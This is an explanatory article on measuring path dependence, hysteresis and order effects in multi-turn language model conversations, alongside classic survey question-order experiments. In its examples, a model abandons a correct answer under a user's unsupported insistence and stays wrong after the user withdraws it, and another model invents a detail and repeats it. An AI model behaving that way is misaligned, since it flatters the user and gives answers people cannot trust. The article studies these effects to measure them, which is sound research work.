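# Measuring path dependence and hysteresis in multi-turn language model behavior

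## What it means for a conversation to leave a lasting effect

Path dependence and hysteresis are two ways a system's past shapes its present behaviour. A system shows path dependence when its behaviour depends on how it reached its present circumstances as well as on the circumstances themselves. It shows hysteresis when someone applies an influence and then removes it, and the system does not return to its earlier state. The textbook example is a steel needle that stays magnetic after the magnet is removed.

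Chat systems built on large language models can show both path dependence and hysteresis. Each answer depends on everything above it in the conversation, so a remark in the second message can change the answer to the twentieth, even if the user withdrew it in between.

Lasting effects matter for benchmark scores. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of medical allocation decisions, reviews evidence that the order of worked examples, the formatting of a prompt and the order of answer options all change results, and it treats them as part of the measurement. Long conversations add a statistical problem. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that every reply depends on the whole history before it, so a hundred turns from one conversation hold less information than a hundred separate conversations, but common evaluation methods treat the two as equal. When researchers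 use models to simulate survey respondents, a simulated respondent's first answer may similarly influence its second. For assistants, it matters whether they can accept a correction. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes conversations in which the model invented a detail early on, repeated it over several turns and ended with a wrong answer.

### The transcript as state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. When the user replies, the software appends the reply and the process restarts. The *transcript* is the full text that the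 model reads before each answer: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's turns and the model's own earlier answers.

If the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed and the system has no outside memory, such as a file of notes on the user, only the text of the conversation carries over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with every request, and may include answers the model never gave. OpenAI also describes its text generation requests as stateless. Both companies can store a conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still works from the stored text.

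Two identical transcripts therefore give the same answer probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between runs. A researcher can copy a conversation, change one sentence and run it again, a procedure known as *replay*. This makes a model much easier to experiment on than a person, who would remember the first run. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) starts from finished conversations, alters the assistant's side and sends the same user messages again.

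In current systems, the visible chat may be only part of the transcript. Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 models by default receive the available reasoning from earlier turns again, although developers cannot see its text. Two chats that look identical on screen may therefore differ in what the model reads. Every model also has a context window, which is the maximum length of text per request. Once a conversation exceeds it, the software has to drop or summarise older turns, and the state is then whatever remains.

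Retracting a remark is different from dropping a turn. When a user writes "Forget what I said about the price," the request adds a sentence to the transcript but leaves the earlier remark in place, and the model processes that remark again before every later answer.

### Choosing a baseline

Some influence of history is therefore built in, and much of it is welcome. If a user mentions a peanut allergy at the start, a recipe forty turns later should still leave out the peanuts. Showing that earlier turns influence later answers is thus not a meaningful finding by itself. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, makes this point about false claims that a user has withdrawn, and instead asks whether the model returns to the answer it would have given without them.

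That answer is the *clean baseline*: the model's answer to the same question in a conversation without the earlier *pressure*, meaning a user's push towards an answer that adds no evidence. Shnaidman illustrates the comparison with the question whether toads are frogs. In a clean conversation the model correctly picks the option that they are. The user then insists that they are different species, and the model switches. Told to ignore the earlier preference and use factual knowledge only, it stays with the wrong option. The *residual gap* puts a number on this. It is the probability of the pushed answer after the pressure is withdrawn, minus its probability at the clean baseline:

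gap = p(pushed answer, after withdrawal) − p(pushed answer, clean)

The subtraction matters because some wrong answers are attractive to a model before anyone argues for them.

Researchers also use other baselines, depending on the question. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a behaviour such as refusing a request becomes more likely once it has occurred. Its baseline is a model without memory, which is equally likely to refuse whether or not its previous answer was a refusal. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measures carryover by comparing two histories, so the measure needs no history-free conversation. A baseline can also be a norm for what the answer ought to be, such as the principle that the order of independent evidence should not change a conclusion.

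### Five effects in one conversation

The terms for these effects overlap in ordinary use, so an invented example may help separate them. A user choosing between two flats, A and B, gives the model some facts about each and asks for a recommendation. In a clean conversation, the model recommends A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30.

*Carryover* is any influence of an earlier turn on a later answer, wanted or not. Suppose the user mentions early on that they use a wheelchair, and flat B has stairs. Twenty turns later, the model recommends A with probability 0.98, which is appropriate carryover. If the user then explains that the wheelchair belongs to a relative who will not be moving in, the probability goes back to 0.70, as it should.

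An *order effect* is a difference in answers caused only by the order in which the same questions or facts were given. Suppose the user puts everything into one opening message. B gets 0.30 when the rents come before the commuting times and 0.45 when they come after. This is an order effect without carryover, because there is no earlier turn.

*Path dependence* means that the final answer depends on how the conversation reached its present content, not only on the content itself. Suppose the user gives the facts in the same order as before, but over three messages, and the model already recommends B after the first. By the third message, it has the same facts as in the clean conversation, but because of its early guess it now gives B a probability of 0.60. Experiments often vary the order and the route together. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares tasks in which the clarified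 request comes first with tasks in which an ambiguous version comes first, so that the model can settle on an interpretation before the clarification arrives.

A conversation shows *hysteresis* when a pressure is applied and then removed or reversed, but the answer does not return to what it was at the same pressure before. Suppose a user insists three times on B without giving a reason, and the probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.90. The user then says they have no preference after all, and the probability falls only to 0.45, leaving a residual gap of 0.15. Physicists usually test for hysteresis with a *sweep*, in which they raise the influence in steps, lower it through the same steps, and measure the loop between the two curves.

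*Drift* is a gradual change in answers as a conversation grows, reversible or not. In this example, the user chats about furniture and repeats the question every ten turns, without applying pressure or adding facts about the flats. B gets 0.30, then 0.34, 0.39 and 0.45. If a short restatement of the facts brings the figure back to 0.30, the answers have drifted without hysteresis.

Drift and hysteresis are both forms of carryover. Hysteresis is usually a form of path dependence too, since a user who never had a preference and one who has dropped it are in the same position at the end. In the last two examples, the drifting conversation and the one with the withdrawn pressure, B ends at exactly 0.45, so a single measurement at the end could not distinguish between them.

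### Probabilities, log-odds and samples

The figures for the two flats assume that someone can observe the model's probabilities. This is straightforward with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researcher stops the model where the answer begins and reads the probability of each possible answer token, called a *read-out* probability. Shnaidman reads the probabilities of the option letters A, B, C and so on, and rescales them to add up to one. Rescaling makes conditions easy to compare but ignores any probability that the model would have replied with something else, such as a question.

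Many studies convert probabilities into *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other:

log-odds of B = ln( p(B) / p(A) )

A log-odds value of zero means even odds. In the example, B starts at ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85, rises to ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 under pressure, and falls back to ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. The residual gap of 0.15 in probability is a gap of 0.65 in log-odds.

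Log-odds are most useful when probabilities are near 0 or 1, because they register shifts that the probabilities barely show. A shift of 1.5 in log-odds raises an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.82, but the same shift raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.998. Researchers call this effect *saturation*.

Armstrong's experiment is a good example of the measure at work. It covers 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The model faces two different yes/no questions about one thing, for instance whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong writes the first answer into the transcript, once as Yes and once as No, and reads the log-odds of Yes on the second question each time:

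coupling = log-odds(second answer, given Yes) − log-odds(second answer, given No)

A positive coupling means that the first answer pulls the second in its own direction. The two transcripts differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference between the read-outs. This is a very clean demonstration of carryover, but it cannot show hysteresis because Armstrong never takes the first answer back.

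A researcher who cannot access the probabilities has to estimate them by *sampling*, which means running the same transcript many times and counting the answers. Small samples are of little use here because 20 runs before the pressure and 20 after it is withdrawn give a standard error of about 0.15 for the difference between 0.30 and 0.45, which is as large as the difference itself. With 200 runs at each stage, the standard error drops to about 0.05.

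Sampling also depends on *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. With two possible answers, the software in effect divides the log-odds by the temperature. In the example, the residual gap is 0.15 at temperature 1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.08 at 2, although the model and the transcripts are the same. At temperature zero the software always takes the likelier token, so the model recommends A both before the pressure and after it is withdrawn, and the measured gap is zero. A study that reports only the top answer at temperature zero can miss a substantial shift, and gaps measured at different temperatures are not comparable.

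Researchers have less and less choice about how to measure these effects in the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which is not possible on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 5. Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also rules out the common technique of writing the first words of an answer and letting the model supply only the letter. The same guide warns that a request fails if it changes earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that followed them. Researchers can still replay a changed conversation on such a model, but only without that reasoning. These restrictions help explain why so much of the detailed evidence comes from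 small open-weight models.

### Events and their order

Social scientists faced the problem of defining historical influence long before chatbots existed. Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had become "a trendy way to say that history matters" and proposed stricter definitions. In a *path-dependent* process, the order of past events can affect the next outcome. In a *phat-dependent* process, which Page named with an anagram of "path", the set of past events matters but their order does not. Page's example is a jury whose members give their opinions one after another. The process is phat-dependent if each juror considers only the number of votes for guilty and innocent so far, and path-dependent if it also matters to them who spoke first.

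The Polya process, the standard illustration of path dependence, fails this test because the order of past draws doesn't affect the odds of the next one if the totals are the same. An urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Early draws permanently affect the mixture, which can settle at any proportion of the two colours. But three maroon draws and one brown, in any order, leave four maroon balls and two brown ones, so the odds for the next draw are the same.

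In conversations, a model can show hysteresis or sensitivity to order without showing the other. For example, a model might add 1 to the log-odds of B each time the user insists on flat B and subtract 1.5 each time the user withdraws that insistence, wherever these messages appear in the transcript. Three insistences and one withdrawal would leave B 1.5 above the baseline in any order, so this model has hysteresis that shuffling the messages would never reveal. A second model that follows only the user's latest statement on the subject is sensitive to order but has no hysteresis, because it returns to the baseline after every withdrawal. An experiment that only reorders messages and one that only withdraws pressure would give opposite results on these two models, and both would be correct because they test different properties.

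Page also distinguishes outcomes from equilibria. History may affect the next outcome without affecting the long run. If the person at the urn adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, every draw still depends on the earlier ones, but the mixture always tends back to half and half. Similarly, a shifted answer one turn after a withdrawal does not prove that the shift would still be there twenty turns later, so a researcher has to keep asking in later turns before calling the effect lasting.

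Page also concedes that any process becomes "state-dependent", meaning that the present state determines the odds of the next outcome, if one defines the state as the entire past. Page rules out this definition by requiring a fixed and finite set of states. But it literally fits a language model, because the transcript is the entire past and determines the odds of the next output. Path dependence and hysteresis become visible only under a coarser description, chosen by the experimenter, that treats two different transcripts as equivalent because they contain the same facts or the same present level of pressure. Whether a difference between the answers counts as a fault depends on whether the two transcripts gave the model equally good reasons for the same answer.

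## When the order of evidence should make no difference

If two transcripts contain the same evidence in a different order, they support an answer equally well. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, both should lead to the same final probability. This norm is called *order-invariance*. It has exceptions, and some experiments on order use cases close to those exceptions.

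### Adding up evidence

Suppose a doctor considers a patient as likely as not to have an infection and orders two tests. The first comes back positive, a result three times as likely in infected patients as in healthy ones. The second comes back negative, a result half as likely in infected patients as in healthy ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn: 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.60. On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes an addition:

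log-odds after = log-odds before + ln( p(evidence, if infected) / p(evidence, if healthy) )

Statisticians call the last term the *weight of evidence*. The positive test has a weight of +1.10 and the negative test a weight of −0.69. The weights add up to +0.41 whichever result the doctor reads first.

Adding fixed weights like this is correct only if the two results are independent given the patient's true condition, meaning that once the condition is known, one result doesn't help predict the other. Order-invariance holds even without independence. If two newspapers print the same agency report, the second one read adds no evidence. A reader should give full weight to whichever paper they read first and none to the other, so the weight of each paper depends on the order but the total doesn't. So it isn't an error for a fact to move an answer more when it comes early, as long as the answer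 after all the evidence is the same in any order.

It also applies only to evidence about a single question. Researchers use other tests, such as the QQ equality, for the order of questions.

### When order carries information

If a user writes that the rent is 900 euros and then that it is 1,100, the second figure naturally reads as a correction, so swapping the sentences changes which figure to believe. Order also matters when facts change over time. "The lift works" followed by "The lift is broken" describes a breakdown, and the reverse describes a repair. Order can also indicate importance, since a friend who lists reasons for moving house may well start with the main one.

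Bayes' rule still holds in all these cases. The order is itself evidence, so the two transcripts no longer contain the same evidence. Experimenters can often prevent this by dating each fact or stating that they shuffled the list. If they don't, a model that accepts the later of two contradictory statements may simply be following a sensible convention of conversation.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an ordering as *task-preserving* if it leaves all the information relevant to the task unchanged. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the relevant information is the number of tosses and the number of heads, so every shuffle is task-preserving. If the first example in a prompt has a special role, moving it changes the task, and the norm that order should make no difference doesn't apply.

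### A formula for discounting earlier evidence

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how a language model departs from Bayes' rule. It starts from the probability of each possible answer before a message arrives. When a message proposes an answer, the formula raises every existing probability to the power 1 + a, multiplies the proposed answer's probability by a factor that represents the push of the message, and rescales everything to add up to one. For the log-odds between two answers, this means:

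log-odds after = (1 + a) × log-odds before + push

When a = 0, this is the addition that Bayes' rule requires. Each new message shrinks the model's existing preference if a is between −1 and 0, and magnifies it if a is positive.

A second message applies the same formula to the result of the first:

log-odds after two messages = (1 + a)² × starting log-odds + (1 + a) × first push + second push

Only the first push is multiplied by 1 + a, so the results of the two orders differ by a × (first push − second push). Two messages with different pushes give the same result in both orders only if a = 0.

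Suppose the choice between flats A and B starts at even odds. One message favours B by 2 in log-odds, another counts against it by 2, and a is −0.2. If the favourable message comes first, the log-odds of B rise to 2 and then fall to 0.8 × 2 − 2 = −0.4. In the reverse order, they fall to −2 and then rise to 0.8 × (−2) + 2 = +0.4. The probability of B ends at 0.40 in the first order and 0.60 in the second, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.50 in both.

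In this example the later message has more influence, which psychologists call *recency*. With a = +0.2 the two results would swap, giving the earlier message more influence, which is *primacy*. The effect compounds over a long conversation, so with a = −0.5, a message followed by four others keeps only a sixteenth of its original influence.

To estimate *a*, Kawada and Kellis gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, with reasoning switched off. They measured the log-odds of various wrong answers against the correct one, then measured again after a calculator tool or a user reported one of the wrong answers. If 1 + *a* is 0.5, the formula halves a wrong answer's starting log-odds from −4 to −2, then adds the push.

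They then tested the formula with two messages on 300 problems per model, presenting each pair in both orders. In the table, the first two columns of numbers give a as measured from single messages, first for the full set of problems and then for the 300 in the two-message test. The last column gives the order effect that Kawada and Kellis measured, per unit of difference between the two pushes. If the formula were exact, the last column would equal the one before it.

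| Model | a, full set | a, two-message problems | Measured order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −0.59 | −0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.36 | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.70 | −0.72 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.49 | −0.63 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.78 | −0.81 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.66 | −0.83 | −0.26 |
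| Qwen3-32B | −0.62 | −0.91 | −0.08 |

Every estimate of a is negative, and so is every measured order effect, so all nine models show recency on these problems. The formula predicts the size of the effect much less reliably. In the Llama models, the measured effect is at least 70% of the predicted one. In the Gemma and Qwen models, it is between about a tenth and a third.

In the same test, two messages together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, which may explain part of the gap. The shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. If it came only from the model discounting the first message, the order effect would be just as large. In Qwen3-32B, the shortfall was 39% but the order effect was only 8%, so most of the shortfall must occur whichever message comes first. Shuffling the messages would not by itself reveal this departure from Bayes' rule for independent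 messages.

The value of *a* also depends on the source of the message, so a single number per model is a simplification. All nine models discounted their existing preference more after a tool report than after a user's sentence. Gemma-4-E4B kept none of its existing preference after a tool report and 60% after a user's sentence.

A negative *a* is not always harmful either. If a model's first guess is overconfident, shrinking it may bring it closer to the truth, but later messages also shrink the effect of earlier evidence. Some of the recency effect may be legitimate, because many of the message pairs gave two different values for the same sum, and a model may reasonably treat the second as a correction.

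The formula also fails when a message is repeated. Kawada and Kellis repeated one tool report up to eight times. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift towards the reported value was 15.5 in log-odds after one report and 14.9 after eight, whereas the formula predicts clear growth. Here the model's behaviour is closer to the norm than the formula's prediction is, because a repeated report, like the second newspaper, adds no evidence.

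### Primacy and recency in people

Decades earlier, *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (Hogarth and Einhorn, 1992) proposed a similar theory in psychology, in which a belief is a number between 0 and 1 that people adjust as evidence comes in. When people judge evidence as simply for or against a claim, in the model a supporting item closes part of the remaining distance to 1, and an opposing item removes part of the existing belief. The same opposing item therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, which Hogarth and Einhorn call a contrast effect.

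Suppose a belief starts at 0.5, and each item moves it half the remaining distance toward 1 if the item is supporting or toward 0 if it is opposing. With the supporting item first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. With the opposing item first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later item has more influence in both cases, which is a recency effect, as in the example of the flats.

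The two theories make different predictions about evidence that all points the same way. In this version of Hogarth and Einhorn's model, two supporting items give the same result in either order, even if one is much stronger, because each item multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by its own fixed fraction. In Kawada and Kellis's formula, with a = −0.2 and even odds at the start, pushes of +3 and +1 give 3.4 if the stronger message comes first and 3.8 if it comes last. An experiment with supporting items of unequal strength could therefore distinguish the two theories.

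Hogarth and Einhorn also predict that the direction of the effect depends on the task. People who state their belief after every item should show recency when the evidence is mixed. People who answer only once, after a short series of simple items, should show primacy, because they start from the first item and adjust for the rest taken together. If the items are complex, people tend to process them one by one even when they answer only at the end, so they should show recency again. In very long series, fading attention favours the early items. We therefore shouldn't expect one fixed bias from people, or from language models.

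### Moving one item of evidence

A position probe tests the effect of order directly by moving one item through an otherwise fixed list. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* with lists of ten experimental results about a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a cancer cell line. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. They placed the strong result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10, kept the others in the same order, and asked the models for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They tested 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology.

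Their measure is the belief when the strong result comes first, minus the average belief when it comes second, third or fourth. A positive number means primacy. They report the difference in decibans (dB), a unit of log-odds equal to about 0.23 on the natural-logarithm scale used so far.

Qwen3-30B-A3B scored +0.69 dB when it answered immediately and +0.20 dB when it reasoned first. GPT-5.6-sol scored −0.03 dB, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, and Claude Opus 5 scored −0.27 dB, a slight recency bias. The largest bias, +1.01 dB, came from a classifier that Igoe and colleagues trained from the Qwen model to output a probability without writing any text. This classifier also had the best overall forecasting score in the study, so a model can forecast accurately and still be affected by the order of the evidence.

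These effects are small. A shift of 1.01 dB raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.56, and a shift of −0.27 dB lowers it by less than two percentage points. But the evidence as a whole also moved the models only a little. In another part of the study, sixteen results moved Claude Opus 5 towards the correct answer by an average of only 1.39 dB.

Reasoning shifted the balance away from the first position by about half a deciban, both in the original Qwen model and in a version that Igoe and colleagues had trained to give better probabilities. In the trained version, this turned a slight primacy effect into a slight recency effect. Testing only the first and last positions can miss an order effect. When the trained model answered without reasoning, the strong result had about as much effect in last place as in first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no order effect.

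The primacy that Igoe and colleagues found in Qwen3-30B-A3B seems to conflict with the recency that Kawada and Kellis found in four other Qwen3 models. Hogarth and Einhorn's distinction between answering once and answering after every item cannot explain the difference, because both experiments measured a single answer at the end. But Kawada and Kellis paired messages that each proposed an answer, while Igoe and colleagues surrounded one strong result with neutral ones. Because the models also differed, it is unclear which difference matters.

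A third experiment compares language models with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown curve from a few measured points. With fixed settings, its final estimate does not depend on the order of the points, so it satisfies the norm exactly. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed language models the same 20 points one at a time, with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order. After each point, they asked for the height of the curve at 41 positions. The study as a whole covers GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and several Llama and Qwen models.

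The Gaussian process always reached the same final state, but a language model could end with different predictions. Lei and Cooper also found that the language model's confidence fell and then recovered as points accumulated, and that it reached its minimum earlier when the informative points came first. This difference doesn't violate order-invariance, because halfway through, the model has seen different points in each order. Order-invariance can be tested only after the twentieth point, when the model has seen the same points in every order.

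### Averaging over orders

One remedy for order effects is to average the model's probabilities over every order, or over a random sample of orders. Chlon and colleagues use this idea to answer an objection to the theory that language models perform Bayesian inference on the examples in a prompt. The objection is that shuffling the examples would not change a Bayesian's predictions but often changes a language model's. They reply that a model can be close to Bayesian on average over orders even if it isn't in any single one.

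Their argument measures how much worse a prediction is than the Bayesian one, using a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. They prove that, for task-preserving orders:

average penalty of a single order = penalty of the averaged prediction + order cost

The order cost is never negative, so averaging the predictions across orders cannot make this penalty worse than that of a typical single order. In the example of the flats, the model gives B a probability of 0.40 in one order and 0.60 in the other. The average is 0.50, the Bayesian answer, so the averaged prediction has no penalty. The penalty for using either order alone is about 0.03 bits.

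The equation holds for any predictor, however bad, so showing that language models are Bayesian on average requires measurements. After 256 random binary digits, Qwen2.5-7B predicted the next digit with a penalty of 0.020 bits, and Qwen2.5-14B with a penalty of 0.011 bits. These are good results on a very simple task, but they do not rule out order effects. Chlon and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictions can vary between orders, and for a penalty of 0.020 bits it allows a typical difference of about 17 percentage points.

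Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between orders. Suppose flat B starts at +3 in log-odds instead of even odds, with the same two messages and a = −0.2. The two orders now end at 1.52 and 2.32, which are probabilities of 0.82 and 0.91. Their average is 0.87, but Bayes' rule gives 0.95. The average is too low because the model discounts its starting preference twice in both orders.

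Igoe and colleagues found errors of this kind in a separate test. They paired a supporting result with an artificial opposing result of equal size, averaged the pair's joint effect over both orders, and compared it with the sum of the two separate effects. The average error was 7.54 dB for Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning, more than ten times its bias in the position probe, and 0.26 dB for GPT-5.6-sol.

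Order effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a model shows primacy on half of the questions and equally strong recency on the other half, its average bias is zero even though every answer depends on the order. We therefore can't conclude from GPT-5.6-sol's average of −0.03 dB that its individual answers are stable. A study needs to report the spread between orders for each question as well as the average.

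Averaging over orders is even harder in long conversations. Ten messages have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so researchers can only sample them. If the model replies after each message, its old replies may no longer fit once the messages are shuffled, so researchers have to generate new ones for each order they sample. The average then mixes the effect of the evidence's order with the effect of the model's own replies.

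## Question-order experiments with human respondents

When a sequence consists of questions instead of evidence, Bayes' rule no longer gives a simple standard for how order should affect the answers. Survey researchers have measured question-order effects for decades, mostly with the *split-ballot experiment*. They randomly split a sample into two halves and ask both the same two questions in opposite orders. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold the same opinions on average, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling error comes from the order.

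Each half also provides a baseline for the other, because people who get a question first haven't yet heard the other one. Their answers correspond to the clean baseline in a language model experiment.

### Clinton and Gore

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they thought Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and the same about Al Gore, the vice president. Half of them got the Clinton question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report the percentages who said yes:

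| | Asked first | Asked second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% | +7 |
| Gore | 68% | 60% | −8 |
| Gore's lead | 18 points | 3 points | −15 |

Both leads in the table compare people from different halves of the sample. Within each half, Gore led by almost the same margin, 10 points when the Clinton question came first and 11 when the Gore question did. A pollster who used only one order would have seen no sign of an order effect.

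### Assimilation, contrast and even-handedness

In the Clinton–Gore poll, the answer about each man moved towards the usual answer about the other. Psychologists call this *assimilation*. The opposite is *contrast*, in which an earlier question pushes the next answer away. David Moore of Gallup reviewed four such experiments in 2002 and found a different pattern in each. Wang and Busemeyer reanalysed them without the respondents who had no opinion, which is why the Clinton and Gore figures here are slightly higher:

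| Questions | First topic, asked first → second | Second topic, asked first → second | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? (1997) | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% | Assimilation |
| Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? (1995) | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% | Contrast |
| Do many white people dislike black people, and the reverse? (1996) | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% | Both rise |
| Should Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? (1999) | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% | Both fall |

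Dole's lead over Gingrich, a fellow Republican, grew from 21 points to 31. The questions were worded the same as those about Clinton and Gore, so wording alone doesn't determine the direction of the effect.

An earlier question can introduce a principle that respondents apply to a later one. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) summarises an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser that used a pair of questions from the Cold War. One asks whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they see it, and the other asks whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. Roughly half of the respondents would admit Communist reporters when that question came first, and nearly three quarters would when it came second.

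Schuman and Presser attribute the effect to a norm of even-handedness. People who have just demanded access for their own country's reporters notice that fairness requires the same for the other side. When the question about Communist reporters comes first, people answer it based on their attitude to communism. Question order has a similar effect on answers about trade restrictions between the United States and Japan.

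The second answer isn't necessarily less accurate. The question about American reporters adds no facts about Communist ones, but it may remind respondents of a principle they already hold. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that such a reminder can change an attitude permanently, so an order effect isn't always just a measurement error.

*Part-whole* effects occur when a specific question comes before a general one. In one survey, fewer people described themselves as "very happy" overall if they had just rated their marriage. They may have taken the general question to mean "apart from your marriage, how happy are you?", which would exclude a mostly happy part of life. In another survey, people judged driving standards in general less harshly after judging young drivers, perhaps because they then left young drivers out of the general judgment.

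### What the earlier question changes

Tourangeau and Rasinski divide answering a question into four stages: interpreting it, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgment and reporting an answer. An earlier question can affect any of these stages.

To study how earlier questions affect the interpretation of later ones, researchers asked about the Monetary Control Bill, a proposal in Congress that few people had heard of. Support was 12.5% after unrelated questions and 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation. The respondents apparently concluded that the bill was meant to fight inflation. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, support was only 8.8%. In a similar experiment on another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue.

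How people interpret a question also depends on conversational norms. People expect a new question to ask for new information, so when a general question follows a specific one, they may leave what they have just said out of their general answer. This explains the result on marriage and happiness, although other researchers haven't always been able to reproduce that result. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that after a long list of specific questions, people instead treat a general question as a request for a summary.

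At the retrieval stage, an earlier question makes some beliefs easier to recall. Respondents were more supportive of legal abortion after four questions on women's rights than after four on traditional values, and support was in between after neutral questions. Abortion was a familiar subject and the question was clear, so the earlier questions probably did not change how respondents interpreted it. In this case the effect was strongest when the earlier questions were scattered. Tourangeau and Rasinski think that people who notice a connection between the questions may deliberately discount the beliefs that the earlier ones bring to mind. In another of their experiments, a block of questions about the government's duty to provide services such as roads and hospitals lowered support for welfare spending.

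Earlier questions also affect the standard people use to make a judgment, as in the reporter experiment. At the reporting stage, respondents may adjust an answer to look consistent with an earlier one, or to look moderate. A split-ballot experiment measures the combined effect of these processes. To separate them, researchers have to vary something else, such as the distance between the questions or the clarity of the wording.

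### How common the effects are

The best-known examples give an exaggerated impression of order effects, because textbook writers choose them for their size. *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (Smith, 1988) examined how often order matters for ordinary questions by comparing answers across three versions of a large American survey. Each version went to a random third of the sample, and many questions appeared next to different questions in each version.

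Smith made 944 comparisons over 1988 and 1989. After an adjustment for how the survey drew its sample, 28 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 47 expected by chance. Smith therefore checked whether each difference recurred in other years and had a plausible cause, and judged that 11 or 12 of the more than 500 questions showed a real effect. These effects averaged 7.5 percentage points. In the largest, the share of respondents who agreed that most people can be trusted was 11 points lower after questions about crime.

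Schuman and Presser found a similar rate in a 1971 Detroit survey. Of 113 questions whose context varied, eight showed significant differences, and only three of those looked real. Smith concludes from the two studies that an unplanned order effect may occur once in every 40 to 60 questions.

This is probably an underestimate for related questions, which are the most likely to affect each other. The General Social Survey kept its questions on a single topic, such as abortion, together in a fixed order, so Smith's comparison could not detect effects within those blocks. The average of 7.5 points has a different bias, since it includes only effects large enough to stand out from sampling error. It therefore doesn't describe the typical influence of one question on another.

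Smith found that broad or ambiguous questions were the most vulnerable to order effects, especially if people had no ready answer. Questions about age, marital status and similar basic facts showed none.

More recent studies also give mixed results. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) covers 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. It tests one even-handedness effect and one contrast or subtraction effect, and finds both in the countries that met the conditions its theory requires. The contrast or subtraction effect, tested with two questions about abortion, also appeared in some countries that did not meet those conditions. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no effect of order on answers to two questions about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe. Their sample of 874 people was large enough to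 detect a shift as large as the one in the reporter experiment, but could easily have missed a shift of two or three points.

Pollsters often deal with order effects by rotating the order of their questions, as CBS News does with its questions about candidates. Rotation stops one fixed order from favouring a particular candidate, but each person's answers can still depend on the order they were given. Averaging a model's probabilities over orders has the same limitation.

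### The QQ equality

The percentages for each politician don't show how individual respondents combined their two answers. Wang and Busemeyer's figures for the Clinton–Gore poll, again without the people who had no opinion, correspond to these numbers of respondents:

| Who is honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 219 (49.0%) | 243 (56.3%) |
| Only Clinton | 20 (4.5%) | 11 (2.5%) |
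| Only Gore | 79 (17.7%) | 86 (19.9%) |
| Neither | 129 (28.9%) | 92 (21.3%) |
| Total | 447 | 432 |

Asking about Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by about seven points and lowered the share who trusted neither by about the same amount. But the share who gave different answers about the two men hardly changed, from 99 of 447 (0.221) when Clinton came first to 97 of 432 (0.225) when Gore came first.

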